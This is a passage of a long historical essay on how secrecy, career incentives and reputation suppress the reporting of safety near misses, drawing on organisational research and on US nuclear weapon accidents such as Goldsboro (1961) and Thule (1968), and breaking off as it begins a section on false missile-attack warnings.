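# How secrecy and reputation suppress the reporting of safety incidents, from nuclear forces to AI companies

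## Near misses and why organisations hide them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a last safeguard held. Organisations that run dangerous technology need to learn from near misses instead of waiting for a disaster. They can do this only if whoever sees a near miss tells somebody who can act on it, and very often nobody does. Military secrecy, fear for a career, concern for a company's reputation and pressure to get on with the work have all kept people from reporting near misses. The problem is old in nuclear forces, power stations, airlines and hospitals, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now have it too.

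An incident is any event that breached or threatened safety, whether or not harm followed, so the term covers both near misses and accidents. A precursor is an earlier, milder event with the same cause as a later accident. A near miss can also be a precursor, but people can recognise a near miss on the day, whereas they can identify a precursor in this strict sense only after the accident. Usage varies, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a study of how American industries use early warnings, uses "precursor" more broadly for any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident. Under-reporting is the gap between the incidents people notice and those they report to someone who could act.

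### Why rare disasters have to be studied through near misses

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but we can infer little about the risk from that record. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 per cent a year, the probability of eighty years without one would still be roughly 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the probability would be 92 per cent.

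Near misses let analysts estimate the risk of an accident without waiting for one, because the yearly chance of an accident is roughly the number of near misses a year times the chance that the last safeguard fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a near miss happens every four years and that the last safeguard fails one time in fifty. The yearly risk is then 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.5 per cent. The least certain figure is the one in fifty, because analysts may be wrong about what else would have had to go wrong. The National Academy of Engineering committee adds that a near miss is inherently ambiguous, since the failure is evidence of danger but the absence of an accident is evidence of safety. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how seriously to take it.

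Near misses are also easier to investigate than accidents, because the equipment is usually intact, the witnesses are alive, and they may be more willing to talk when no one is suing. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter on assessing the risk of nuclear war, the political scientist Andrew Bennett credits the study of incidents as well as accidents with much of the improvement in airline safety and anaesthesia. He thinks nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because the events are few and the people involved have very strong incentives to hide them.

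Catherine Tinsley (2023), who studies how people judge risk, writes that near misses come before many man-made disasters, if not most. This claim calls for a little caution, because investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find some warning, and they seldom count the similar warnings that led to nothing.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania that certain systems will sometimes fail even when they are well managed. His normal accident theory describes these systems as interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned for, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before the operators have time to understand it. Perrow thought backups were of limited help because they add complexity and because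 people who trust them take more risks.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others answered with what became high reliability theory, which holds that good design, training, redundancy and learning can make hazardous organisations very safe. They had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where errors could kill at any moment but rarely did. Daniel Little's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they thought they had found: leaders put safety first, independent channels back each other up, the people closest to a danger have authority to respond, training never stops, and the organisation learns from its accidents and near misses.

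Neither camp has won the argument. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac, Marais and Carroll, 2009) points out that nuclear weapons and aircraft have few accidents, though Perrow rated both as complex and tightly coupled, and that refineries and chemical plants have many, though he put manufacturing at the safe end of his chart. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from their accident records, which would make the theory circular. But the high reliability examples are weak too. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Its safety therefore does not show that an organisation can run a tightly coupled system safely.

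In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, using previously classified archives. Andy Robertson, reviewing the book for a military health journal, describes how Sagan examined episodes from the Cuban missile crisis onwards, then used later events to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones. Sagan concluded that they mostly had not. Perrow's complexity and tight coupling were part of his explanation, but in a conference summary also titled *Limits of safety* he added a third condition, that the members of these organisations have "parochial interests" which constrain learning from accidents and near-accidents. A commander who hopes for promotion, or an air force that wants to keep its bombers on alert, gains little from a frank account of what went wrong. Incomprehension, political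 manoeuvring and cover-ups all limited what the organisations learned, and secrecy kept the record from outsiders who might have corrected it.

Leveson and colleagues object that one can read Sagan's near misses either as luck or as proof of robust defences. They are right, and counting near misses won't settle which reading is correct. But a historian can check directly whether an organisation learned from its near misses, and high reliability theorists include such learning among their conditions for reliability. If the people who needed to know about a near miss never heard of it, that condition was not met, even if there was no explosion.

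### Where the news stops

News of a near miss can fail to spread for four reasons. People may not notice the event, they may mistake it for a success, they may see the danger but not report it to their superiors, or the organisation may learn the lesson but not share it with anyone outside.

Organisations often fail to notice near misses because safety systems are designed to keep failures from having consequences. When a backup catches a fault, the shift goes on as normal. Michal Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that redundant layers of protection obscure signs of danger. She also describes how organisations "define away" a danger. Air traffic controllers once failed to report a near miss over New York's La Guardia airport because, technically, it did not meet the definition of an operational error. Lowering the threshold for reporting would catch more of the unfamiliar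 events that nobody thought to list, but it would also give analysts too many false alarms.

Noticing problems also costs money. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and found that the distribution of attention, knowledge and resources affected whether staff recognised a potential problem. An organisation with no spare resources can drift towards disaster even if nobody hides anything.

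### Near misses read as successes

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge near misses. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or narrowly avoided failure partly by chance. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. So the participants, including those from NASA, judged the manager largely by luck.

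In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether this affects what people do next. They gave two groups the same failure data for a simulated operation, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that their choices did not fit well with the explanation that they had reasonably taken the system's past survival as evidence that it may survive again.

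Although these judgements concern imaginary projects, with nothing at stake, professionals seem to respond in much the same way. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about fictional flights into doubtful weather and treated the close calls much like the safe outcomes. The space shuttle *Columbia* is a real and fatal case. Foam had broken off the external tank and struck the orbiter in 65 of the 79 shuttle missions for which photographs existed, according to the National Academy of Engineering committee. Engineers at first treated the strikes as warnings, but began to see them as routine as one flight after another came home, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced the heat protection on *Columbia*'s wing, and the orbiter broke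 up on re-entry.

How people respond to a near miss depends partly on how it is presented. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin distinguish near misses that people see as "resilient", where the defences appear to have worked, from those they see as "vulnerable", where only luck prevented an accident. According to AIHA's summary of their research, *Interpreting near misses*, the resilient version makes people take substantially fewer precautions. The vulnerable version leaves them about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss, so safety officers can't count on a scare to improve behaviour.

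Leadership may do more to help organisations recognise near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, researchers who reviewed in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

### Reports that never go up

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a Harvard team that was measuring medication errors in hospitals. Trained investigators counted the errors while she measured how well the nursing units worked together. She expected the units with better teamwork to make fewer mistakes. But in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) reported that, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where the staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. The highest detected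 rate was more than ten times the lowest, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

Good managers might have caused more errors, or worked on busier wards. To find out, Edmondson sent in a second researcher to observe and interview the staff, without telling him her results or hypothesis. His account matched her hypothesis. In some units nurses described mistakes as normal things to write down, but in others managers punished nurses for them. One nurse recalled, in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. A correlation across only eight units is weak evidence by itself, but the blind interviews make her explanation credible.

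A study at a Dutch chemical plant suggests that removing the fear of punishment is not enough to get all errors reported. The plant's near-miss scheme guaranteed freedom from punishment and received two reports a day from about 200 employees. Yet almost nobody reported errors that they had made and then corrected themselves. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 such errors and said they would have reported three of them.

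None of the operators mentioned fear or shame. They wrote that there was nothing to learn from the event, that the scheme was not meant for such things, that they had fixed the problem, or that nothing had come of it. Yet they judged that the errors, if left uncorrected, could have been as serious as the events they normally reported. This surprised the plant's managers, some of whom had expected fear to be the reason. The evidence comes from one shift at one well-run plant, so it doesn't establish how common this is elsewhere, but it shows that a scheme can remove the threat of punishment and still miss most near misses of a particular kind.

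Large organisations also suffer from what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as poor communication between the layers of an administration. Each layer passes on a little less than it received, even if no one intends to conceal anything.

### News that never leaves the organisation

About a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident, a clear precursor occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, and control room signals misled the operators for a time before they recovered. The plant's management documented the event and learned from it, but the lesson did not reach the managers at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open there too, the operators also misread the signs, and part of the core melted.

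The National Academy of Engineering committee says companies are reluctant to share news of near misses because they worry about giving away proprietary knowledge, damaging their image and inviting legal trouble. The legal worry also discourages written reports within the company. In an American lawsuit after an accident, the other side can often obtain reports that staff wrote beforehand, and a report the company ignored is worse for it than no report. Some organisations therefore prefer to hear about problems by word of mouth. This may be sound legal advice, but it leaves the next shift without a written record of the problems.

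### What a falling count means

Edmondson's point about error rates can be put as a formula:

reports received = true events × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The figures below are invented, as an illustration. A plant receives 40 reports in one year and 20 in the next.

| | True events | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
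| Second year, if the work is safer | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Second year, if staff are more silent | 200 | 50% | 20% | 20 |
| Second year, if staff are less attentive | 200 | 25% | 40% | 20 |
| Second year, if the work is more dangerous and staff much more silent | 400 | 50% | 10% | 20 |

A manager who sees only the last column cannot tell these second years apart, even though in one of them the plant has become twice as dangerous. Tamuz similarly argues that the number of voluntary reports in real schemes is not a reliable measure of safety, because it changes with the incentives for reporting. Rewarding a low count makes matters worse. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) looks at bonus schemes that reward supervisors and workers for reducing injury rates as a possible cause of under-reporting. A supervisor can earn such a bonus by preventing injuries or,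 more easily, by discouraging people from mentioning them.

Organisations can estimate how many events occur by adding a second count that does not depend on people's willingness to report. Suppose a plant receives 40 reports in a year, and auditors searching its logs find 50 events, 10 of which were also reported. Then about a fifth of events are being reported, so the 40 reports imply around 200 events. The estimate assumes that auditors find unreported events as easily as reported ones, which will be false if people have removed unreported events from the logs. Some hospitals similarly audit patients' charts or search them by computer. Tamuz notes that such surveillance gives better counts than voluntary reporting, but less information about why things went wrong.

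### Why near misses are easier to hide than accidents

Someone who has made a mistake has to decide whether to report it. Reporting has a downside, *C*, which may be blame, a black mark on their record or half an hour of paperwork. Staying silent has a downside, *F*, only if someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Leaving conscience aside, this person will keep quiet whenever *C* is greater than *q* × *F*.

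Accidents and near misses differ most in *q*, the chance of discovery. An accident leaves wreckage and injuries, and leads to an investigation. If *C* is 10 and *F* is 40 (again, invented numbers), and the chance of discovery after an accident is 95 per cent, silence carries an expected penalty of 38, so it is better to own up. If the chance of discovery after a near miss is 5 per cent, the expected penalty for silence is 2. Reporting a near miss may bring less blame than reporting an accident, but even if *C* falls to 3, silence still carries the lower expected penalty.

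The evidence fits this reasonably well. One earlier study reviewed by van der Schaaf and Kanse found that health workers were more likely to report an event when it had harmed a patient, and another found that flight crews were less likely to report an error nobody else had seen. The Dutch operators fit as well, although they were not afraid, because when *q* × *F* is close to zero, the bother of filling in a form is enough to stop people reporting.

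Harsher punishment for concealment is a poor remedy. In the example, *F* would have to rise from 40 to more than 200 to make reporting a near miss worthwhile, and people are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes in a workplace with penalties like that. Lowering *C* is more promising, and the confidential reporting scheme in American aviation is meant to do this.

Organisations face the same calculation as individuals, but they risk liability and damage to their reputation rather than blame. An organisation that can lawfully keep its records secret has a very low *q*.

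### When secrecy is legitimate

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Classification legally restricts government information to people with clearance, which keeps weapon designs from those who would copy them and war plans from the adversary. Compartmentalisation limits what any one spy can steal by giving each person only the secret information their task requires. A frank report of a near miss can be dangerous because it describes how a safeguard failed, and a saboteur could exploit the weakness until engineers fix it.

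Secrecy can reduce the risk of nuclear war. Bennett thinks it unlikely that India or Pakistan could have disarmed the other with a first strike in their crises of 1999 and 2002, because the places where each stored its weapons and might launch them were secret. A detailed public account of a mishap at one of those sites could have revealed its location. Businesses have a similar but weaker case for secrecy. The National Academy of Engineering committee accepts that their concern for proprietary information is valid, but still wants them to be more open with outsiders.

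These arguments justify keeping certain details from certain people, but not keeping a fault from the cleared engineer who maintains the same weapon at another base, though strict compartmentalisation can do this. They also do not justify secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider cannot tell whether a file was classified to protect a weapon's design or someone's career. Bennett therefore treats the publicly known nuclear close calls as a lower bound and presumes that the true number is higher.

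## Bomber crashes and nuclear weapon safety in the United States, 1961 to 1990

Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the US Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers during the Cold War. Its commanders feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy the bombers on the ground, so from the late 1950s until 1968 they kept some in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, a practice called airborne alert. Some of these aircraft caught fire, collided or broke up while carrying nuclear weapons.

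In earlier bomb designs, the plutonium or uranium core stayed apart from the explosives until the crew armed the weapon, so a crash was very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. Bombers on alert needed weapons that were ready at once, so the military introduced "sealed-pit" bombs, which had the core already inside. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that senior officers were confident these bombs were safe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer who briefed President Eisenhower in 1958 told him the probability "approaches zero".

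Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, were less confident. In a secret study of February 1959, Carl Carlson, a young physicist there, apparently wrote that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) explains the difficulty in *The final switch*, using a formulation he heard from the journalist Eric Schlosser. A nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off when ordered to and never otherwise, and the two requirements can conflict.

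Carlson had to collect his accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel for reporting all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for designing the weapons. He also wrote that commanders might mistake an accidental detonation for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war", or that the public reaction might force a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Anyone who feared such a curtailment had good reason to prevent accidents and also to play them down.

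### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 23 January 1961 a B-52 leaking fuel broke apart in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crewmen died, according to The Spokesman-Review, and two 3.8-megaton hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

According to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, the Air Force reported at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. By the following month, investigators at Sandia knew there had been a danger. As the aircraft broke up, it had tugged on lanyards that pulled the safety pins out of the bombs, which a crew member would normally have had to do. Both bombs had then begun to arm themselves, as they would have over a target.

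One of the bombs came down by parachute, went through nearly the whole arming sequence and landed mostly intact. Schlosser told the American radio programme *Fresh Air*, in an interview excerpted by the History News Network, that it produced a firing signal when it hit the ground. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented it from exploding. The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery needed for detonation. But the impact turned its switch to "armed" and, luckily, also damaged the contacts. A crash could therefore move the same switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding.

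Sandia's analysts urged the military to quickly extend an existing programme to remove the lanyards so that it covered all bombs of that family on airborne alert. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also learned what had happened, and a few years later he remarked that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Officials with clearance could thus find out about Goldsboro, but the public in North Carolina had only the Air Force's assurance.

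In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the crash in a secret two-page memo titled "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb". He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). He also concluded that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role" (The Christian Science Monitor, *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*). SAC had stopped flying airborne alert the year before. Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Guardian published it in September 2013, more than 52 years after the crash.

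Jones's reading of how close the first bomb came to exploding seems better than a more optimistic one, because the switch in the other bomb had turned and, as the National Security Archive notes, the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. An optimist can fairly reply that the switch in the first bomb did what its designers intended, and that one safeguard out of several is still a safeguard. The details are easy to get wrong even now. When the Archive published Sandia's 1961 analysis, its editor at first thought that the free-falling bomb had come closer to exploding, and he corrected this after hearing from Schlosser.

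### Thule, January 1968

Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland had a large radar that watched for Soviet missiles on their way to North America. If the radar went silent, SAC would not know whether it had broken down or been destroyed in a Soviet attack. So from 1961, a B-52 circled above the base so that its crew could see what had happened and report it. The plane carried hydrogen bombs because SAC wanted to be able to send it straight on to attack.

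In 1966, McNamara proposed cutting the airborne alert, arguing that the radar was fully working, missiles had made the bombers redundant, and the country could save $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. According to doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, SAC kept using one of the four to watch Thule without telling civilian authorities in Washington, because it had decided that they had no "need to know" such operational details.

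On 21 January 1968, the crew of the Thule bomber complained of the cold about six hours into their flight. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) describes how foam cushions that Major Alfred D'Amario had put near a heating vent caught fire. The pilot turned towards the base for an emergency landing, but smoke filled the cabin and the electrical power failed, so he ordered everyone out. Six of the seven men survived. The empty aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off, scattering radioactive debris. There was no nuclear explosion, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash.

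In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan considers what would have happened if the bomber had crashed into the base. Headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, whose crew was supposed to report why the radar had gone silent. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, detectors at the base would have registered it. All this would have looked very much like a Soviet attack, so the crash could have caused the kind of false alarm that SAC had sent the bomber to prevent.

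Planners had thought about parts of this problem. Carlson had warned in 1959 that commanders might mistake an accident for the start of a war. Staff at Thule practised for accidents with nuclear-armed aircraft, and three B-52s carrying nuclear weapons made emergency landings there in 1967, according to ARCUS's *Greenland*, a survey of the island's place in defence policy. After a nuclear-armed B-52 crashed in Maryland in 1964, the American ambassador and a senior Danish official discussed what the Danish government could tell parliament if one crashed at Thule. But Sagan concluded that the officers who planned the mission had not foreseen that the monitoring aircraft might itself create the false appearance of an attack.

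His scenario requires a lot of bad luck, and other US warning radars, in Alaska and England, would have detected no missiles. Officers might well have waited for more evidence. Still, SAC ran the mission because it thought officers might have to decide quickly whether silence from Thule meant war. If civilian officials really did not know about the bomber, they would have had little basis for suggesting that it had crashed.

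### What Denmark's leaders knew

Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose public policy barred nuclear weapons from its territory. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked the prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether he wished to be told before the United States put any there. Hansen replied in writing that he saw no need to comment. He described his statement as informal, personal and highly secret, and each side was to keep only one copy. He also insisted that there be no publicity, then or later. The State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks* shows that officials in Washington took his lack of comment as consent.

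Hansen intended very few people to see the paper. American officials could not find their copy when they looked for it in 1968, and the text survives only because the Danes kept theirs.

The United States stationed four bombs at Thule for part of 1958, and later probably 48 nuclear warheads for the anti-aircraft missiles that defended the base until 1965. Bombers on airborne alert crossed Greenland every day. Danish ministers knew some of this. A Danish liaison officer at Thule sent monthly reports to Copenhagen, and SAC briefed Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag on the overflights in general terms in April 1966, according to ARCUS, which draws on the later Danish inquiry.

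The day after the crash, Krag nevertheless announced that aircraft carrying nuclear bombs could not fly over Greenland. American officials were bitter and reminded his ambassador of Hansen's paper. On 29 January Krag issued a new statement saying that such flights were "not occurring", which was accurate because the United States had suspended them a week earlier. The bomber had been circling over the base, but officials of both countries maintained that it had approached Greenland only because of its emergency, according to Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate*, an account by the researcher Hans Kristensen.

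In May 1968 the United States and Denmark agreed that the Americans would not store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over it without Danish permission. The National Security Archive's *United States and Greenland* (2025) records a secret understanding that made an exception for a defence emergency. After a Danish official told the Americans not to "dump your garbage in someone else's doorway", they also promised to remove the contamination.

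The story came out in the 1990s, when researchers obtained American documents. Danish ministries refused Kristensen's requests for files in 1993 and 1994, citing national security. In the summer of 1995 the Danish foreign minister assured the press that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland, and within days he learned from an American letter that they had. The government then commissioned an inquiry from the Danish Institute of International Affairs. According to Nukestrat's *The investigation*, the institute's researchers reported in 1997 that Danish governments had publicly banned nuclear weapons while secretly accepting them. The researchers had good access to Danish archives but no special access to American ones, and their inquiry covered only the period up to 1968.

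There were legitimate reasons for hiding an armed bomber's route from the Soviet Union. But Hansen and his successors also kept the secret from Danish voters and from the Greenlanders who lived under the flights, so neither group could object to a risk that their government had accepted for them.

The secrecy also made later reassurances harder to believe. Danish media reported in 1987 and 2000, and the BBC in 2008, that one of the four bombs might still be on the seabed. Christensen (2009), in *The Marshal's Baton*, reviewed 348 declassified documents for the Danish government and rejected the claim. Within six days of the crash, the recovery team had found convincing evidence that at least three bombs had exploded on or above the ice. The searchers were probably missing a piece of uranium from inside one weapon rather than a whole bomb. But censors had deleted passages about the search,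 and for two decades journalists inferred from the gaps that a bomb was missing.

### Thirty-two accidents or 1,200 weapons

The Defense Department's public list, which covers 1950 to 1980, is usually said to contain 32 accidents with nuclear weapons. Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) cites a Sandia study that found about 1,200 weapons had been involved in "significant" accidents and incidents by early 1968. The two figures are compatible because the list counts accidents, while the study counted weapons and included incidents as well as accidents.

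The Defense Department counted each event once, and called it an accident only if there was a fire or conventional explosion involving a weapon, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, or a danger to the public. Sandia counted each weapon involved and included lesser mishaps, such as a crew dropping a bomb while handling it. The Thule crash, which involved four weapons, is one accident on the public list but would add four to Sandia's total.

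Counting weapons instead of events explains only a little of the gap. Even if each of the 32 accidents on the public list had involved four weapons, the total would be 128, about a tenth of Sandia's figure. Most of the difference must come from Sandia's lower threshold for including a case. Many of the extra cases were probably harmless, so the figure of 1,200 is not a count of narrow escapes. The longer list is still far more useful to an engineer who wants to know what drops, fires and electrical faults do to a weapon. Both lists leave out whatever units did not report.

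### The engineers' warnings

It is unclear whether or when the Defense Department set up the reporting channel that Carlson had asked for. Sandia did receive some information directly. After Goldsboro, for example, investigators sent parts of the bombs to the laboratory for analysis. According to Schlosser, Robert Peurifoy, a senior weapon engineer at Sandia, later read the accident files and became convinced that some of the bombs on alert were not safe enough.

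After the crash at Thule and a similar one at Palomares in Spain in 1966, officials reconsidered what counted as safe. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission, set a standard that a weapon in an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear detonation. If all 1,200 weapons in the Sandia count had been in such accidents and had met this standard, the chance of even one nuclear explosion would have been about 0.1 per cent.

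In 1972 Sandia's engineers devised a way to meet the safety requirement. They placed the parts that fire the bomb inside a protected region and put two "strong links" in the circuit, both of which must close before the weapon can arm. One closes only when an operator enters a specific code, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of its intended flight. A "weak link" in the same region breaks if a fire heats the weapon beyond a set limit, which prevents the bomb from arming. At Goldsboro the aircraft pulled out the pins as it broke up, much as a crew member would have, but it could not have entered a code.

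New bombs had the system from 1977, but thousands of older ones did not. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, set out the engineers' concerns in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. Schlosser treats the letter as the start of a long campaign to have the older weapons modified, retired or taken off alert aircraft.

A formal review in the mid-1970s supported the engineers. The reviewers could not predict at what point a fire or crash would cause a nuclear detonation, or calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. Taken literally, this finding might have meant replacing the whole stockpile. Because no accidental detonation had occurred, senior officials decided it was acceptable to "do more studies" and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived. R. N. Brodie, who wrote Sandia's internal history of the subject, reported that the laboratory's experts found this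 "laissez-faire" attitude disturbing. The officials had treated near misses as evidence of safety, much as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments did.

The engineers then identified the four weapons that most urgently needed attention. These included the B28, the type of bomb that had burned at Thule, and the Nike-Hercules, whose warheads were kept at the base until 1965. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle. Some improvements followed, but the same four weapons remained a concern, according to the National Security Archive.

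On 15 September 1980, an engine caught fire on a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The plane was carrying B28 bombs and short-range attack missiles (SRAM-As). According to Schlosser, the fire burned for about three hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons, and it went out after a firefighter climbed aboard and shut off the fuel. Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, later told senators in a closed hearing that the contamination might have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. Yet Strategic Air Command kept SRAM-As on alert bombers for almost ten more years.

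### The Drell panel

Official reviewers repeatedly found that safety improvements had been delayed. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that engineers had identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer, but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. In 1988, an Energy Department group wrote that "attention to safety has waned". By then the government had at least barred unmodified B28s from alert duty, according to a 1988 report published by The Black Vault.

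In May 1990 the Senate Armed Services Committee held a public hearing on the matter. Energy Department officials admitted that several types of warhead had had problems that could make them burst open and scatter radioactive debris, but testified that all were now safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that the directors of the three weapons laboratories then undercut this assurance. They unanimously recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers, which appeared to surprise both responsible departments, according to the Roanoke Times (1990).

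By December the government had temporarily done so. That month the House Armed Services Committee published *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the findings of a panel of scientists led by the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel was concerned that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended. It wanted independent "red teams" to look for faults in each weapon and to have direct access to senior officials if the designers disagreed. It also wanted the military to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

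### The case for the safety record

The strongest point in the military's favour is that none of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Ray Kidder, a physicist who reviewed the weapons for Congress, wrote in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons and Related Nuclear Test Requirements* that the weapons' 45-year record in this respect "has been perfect". The Drell panel also praised the record and added that no accident had spread plutonium since airborne alert ended in 1968.

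Good engineering accounts for some of this. Designers had worked to ensure that an explosion starting at a single point in the conventional charge, as in a crash, would not set off a nuclear one, and the bombs at Palomares and Thule produced no nuclear explosion. New weapons were also much safer than those they replaced. By the mid-1990s, even the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that the remaining arsenal was fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion and that the Drell panel's concerns were mostly resolved, largely because the military had retired the older weapons.

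But the improvements came after the years of greatest exposure, and a perfect record over 45 years is compatible with a yearly risk that few people would accept. The Drell panel warned against complacency, however successful "and lucky" a system had been, and luck clearly played a part at Goldsboro and Grand Forks.

### Why the repairs took so long

Secrecy cannot fully explain the delay, because the officials who could have ordered the repairs had the necessary clearance and knew about the problem. Sandia had told them in the 1970s, and they had agreed with much of what it said. The Drell panel also found no technical reason for the delay, and noted that the departments had quickly dealt with a serious fault in nuclear artillery shells.

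Cost and readiness explain more. The budget for improving the stockpile prioritized new weapons, so old ones stayed in service while the military waited for replacements. The SRAM II, for instance, was due to replace the SRAM-A. Safety features could also make a weapon less effective. An explosive that resists fire and impact has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so using it means a heavier warhead or a smaller yield.

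Careers mattered as well. An officer from the service that would use a weapon always chaired the committee that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. The Drell panel called this a built-in conflict of interest. It is an example of the parochial interests Sagan describes in *Limits of safety*.

Secrecy protected these priorities from challenge. Voters and most members of Congress could not press for repairs to weapons whose faults they had never heard of. Changes came much faster once problems became public. The United States suspended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, which could not be hidden. McNamara had failed to end the alert two years earlier, although he knew how close the Goldsboro accident had come to a nuclear explosion. The SRAM-A came off alert within months of the laboratory directors' public testimony, some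 fifteen years after the Fowler letter.

The timing in 1990 does not clearly show that publicity influenced officials, because the Cold War was ending and keeping missiles on alert bombers mattered less than before. Similarly, by 1968 SAC already had long-range missiles that could do much of the bombers' work. Publicity seems to have influenced officials most easily when they had less to lose by giving up readiness.

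## False warnings of missile attack, 1962 to 1983

A false warning of missile attack may last only a few minutes and leave behind only log entries. A bomber crash might set off one bomb, but a false warning could persuade a government to launch hundreds of missiles in the belief that the other side had already done so.

By 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, received data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and from radars that tracked missiles in flight. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, which also received some of the sensor data directly: SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's backup in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes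 what happened when the data looked threatening or ambiguous. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" by telephone to compare what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and started precautions such as getting command aircraft ready to take off. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

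### Moorestown, October 1962

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars all faced north. The Air Force hurriedly pointed three other radars at Cuba, in a project code-named Falling Leaves. The best of them was at Moorestown, New Jersey. Its operators expected a missile from Cuba to hit the southern United States within five minutes of detecting it.

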